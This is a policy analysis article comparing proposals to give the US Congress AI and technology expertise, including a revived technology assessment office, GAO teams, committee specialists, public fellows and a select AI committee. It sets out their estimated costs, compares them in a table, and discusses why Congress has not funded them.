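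The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes a hub much like the Brennan Center's. Both proposals suggest starting with subjects like AI, where the parties have not yet taken sides, so they are probably the same idea published by two organizations. The Federation suggests about 100 employees but gives no cost. At GAO's average pay and benefits, that staff would cost about $21.5 million a year. There appears to be no bill to create either hub.

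Lasting contact with experts would help when an aide leaves, because the successor could call the same council. But The New Republic argues that Congress already gets more advice than it can handle and mainly lacks people who can sort through it. A hub that only made introductions would add to the excess. Its value would depend on whether its staff told members which claims the evidence supports, which is harder and more controversial than running a network.

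### More specialists on committees

Committee aides are the only people in these plans who would routinely write bills, but committees lost more than 1,000 staff posts over three decades, according to the Brennan Center. The House Science Committee's staff fell by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016.

Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019 for *Congressional Brain Drain*. They found that 43% planned to leave by the end of the Congress they were working in, and that longer-serving staff knew measurably more about procedure and policy. They recommend higher pay, fewer limits on hiring in the House, and raises for staff who complete advanced training. They also want Congress to reward offices with low turnover, which would give members a reason to care about turnover.

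Hiring two AI specialists for each party on the five main committees that handle AI would add 20 people. They would cost about $4.3 million a year at GAO's average cost per employee, less than the latest request for a new OTA. Each chamber sets its committees' budgets at the start of a Congress, so the new majorities could begin in early 2027 without waiting for a bill to create an agency.

These specialists would still be the most exposed to changes of party control, and higher pay does nothing about that.

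### Fellows on the public payroll

Private organisations currently pay most of the technologists who come to Congress as fellows. Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, thinks these fellowships do some good, but he asked Transformer why Congress relies on them for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

Two of the drafts would allow publicly paid temporary appointments. The Tech FUTURES Act would let GAO employ science and technology fellows for up to two years, and Takano's bill would allow appointments of up to one year. A class of 15, the size of TechCongress's in 2026, would cost about $3.2 million a year at GAO's average cost per employee. Public funding would remove concerns about who pays the fellows, but it wouldn't ensure that they stay. An expert who came from an AI company for a year might return to it with useful contacts in Congress. Takano's bill calls for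 measures to address such conflicts of interest.

### A new committee on AI

Since the election, Democrats have also discussed creating a committee for AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, as recently as October had not ruled out a select panel, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. He lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea.

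A dedicated committee could keep a group of AI specialists together. But the House must renew a select committee in each Congress, and a new majority can let it lapse, which would end its staff's jobs.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Outlasts the individual? | Survives a change of majority? | Answers within days? | Helps draft bills? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived technology office | $6 million requested; near $100 million for a full equivalent | Yes | Probably, if it keeps its funding | Within 14 days | Analyses proposals |
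| GAO team in law | $13.4 million | Yes | Yes, if it keeps its funding | Often | Comments on drafts |
| Science adviser | Not stated | Partly | Doubtful | Probably | By lending staff |
| Expert hub at GAO | About $21.5 million (estimate) | Yes | Yes, if it keeps its funding | Yes | A little |
| 20 committee specialists | About $4.3 million (estimate) | Only if they stay or keep good files | Often not | Yes | Yes |
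| 15 public fellows at GAO | About $3.2 million (estimate) | Only if GAO hires them | Yes | Yes | Depends on the placement |
| Select committee on AI | Not stated | Partly | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The better a proposal retains knowledge, the less it helps with drafting bills. Lending staff is the most promising way to do both. A GAO specialist could spend a year with a committee while it wrote an AI bill, then return to GAO and help the next majority. GAO already lends some staff to committees. The Congressional Research Service used to, and the Brennan Center reported in 2023 that House appropriators had explored reviving the practice. Lending costs little because the specialists are already on the payroll. However, GAO would have to lend to both parties, or members would start to see its staff as partisan.

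### Cost, duplication and bias

Even $100 million a year is tiny by federal standards. The Brennan Center's best example of what poor advice can cost is a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras on the Mexican border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011 before the government cancelled it. There were signs of technical trouble by 2007, but members seem to have relied on assurances from Boeing, which was building it. The money spent on the fence would have paid for Graves's version of the OTA for about ten years. The OTA's job was to check such claims, though nobody can know whether it would have caught the problem.

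Duplication is a more serious objection. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that GAO can now meet "almost any congressional S&T need". To address this, Takano's bill would require the new office to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, who supports an independent office with its own budget, pointed to the threat of deep cuts at GAO. Having two offices would make this expertise harder to eliminate, but a $6 million office would be a poor backup for a team several times its size. If Congress has only $6 million to spend, more specialists at GAO or on committees would probably do more good.

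A central office could also give every member the same mistaken view. The OTA's critics on the right thought it was too quick to cast doubt on conservative ideas. Its supporters included Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who sat on its board and called it one of Congress's few truly neutral sources. Having a balanced board and publishing figures on each party's requests are reasonable safeguards against favouritism. They protect less against errors that both parties' experts share, a real danger in a field where a few companies and donors employ or fund many of the specialists. Councils whose members were chosen because they disagree would help more. An evenly divided board could also refuse to study AI risk if the subject became partisan.

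### Why Congress hasn't paid for it

Kosar argues that Congress could give its support agencies whatever size and budget it likes, but doesn't seem to want to. Voters tend to think Congress has too many staff already, so members gain little by asking for more. Morgan and Jon Peha, a former congressional aide, took a similar view in 2003, writing that most members were unlikely to act unless people outside Congress pressed them to.

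The history of Takano's bill supports this, because partisan opposition cannot fully explain why the office never got its $6 million. The design has been available since 2019, and Democrats controlled the House for the first four years of that period and the Senate for two of those years.

Public pressure may be greater now. Lau and colleagues report that more than half the voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But a voter who wants Congress to control AI companies is unlikely to ask for a larger GAO, and President Trump would still have to sign the spending bill that pays for one. Committee hiring is the easiest place for the new majorities to start, because they will be choosing staff in January anyway.
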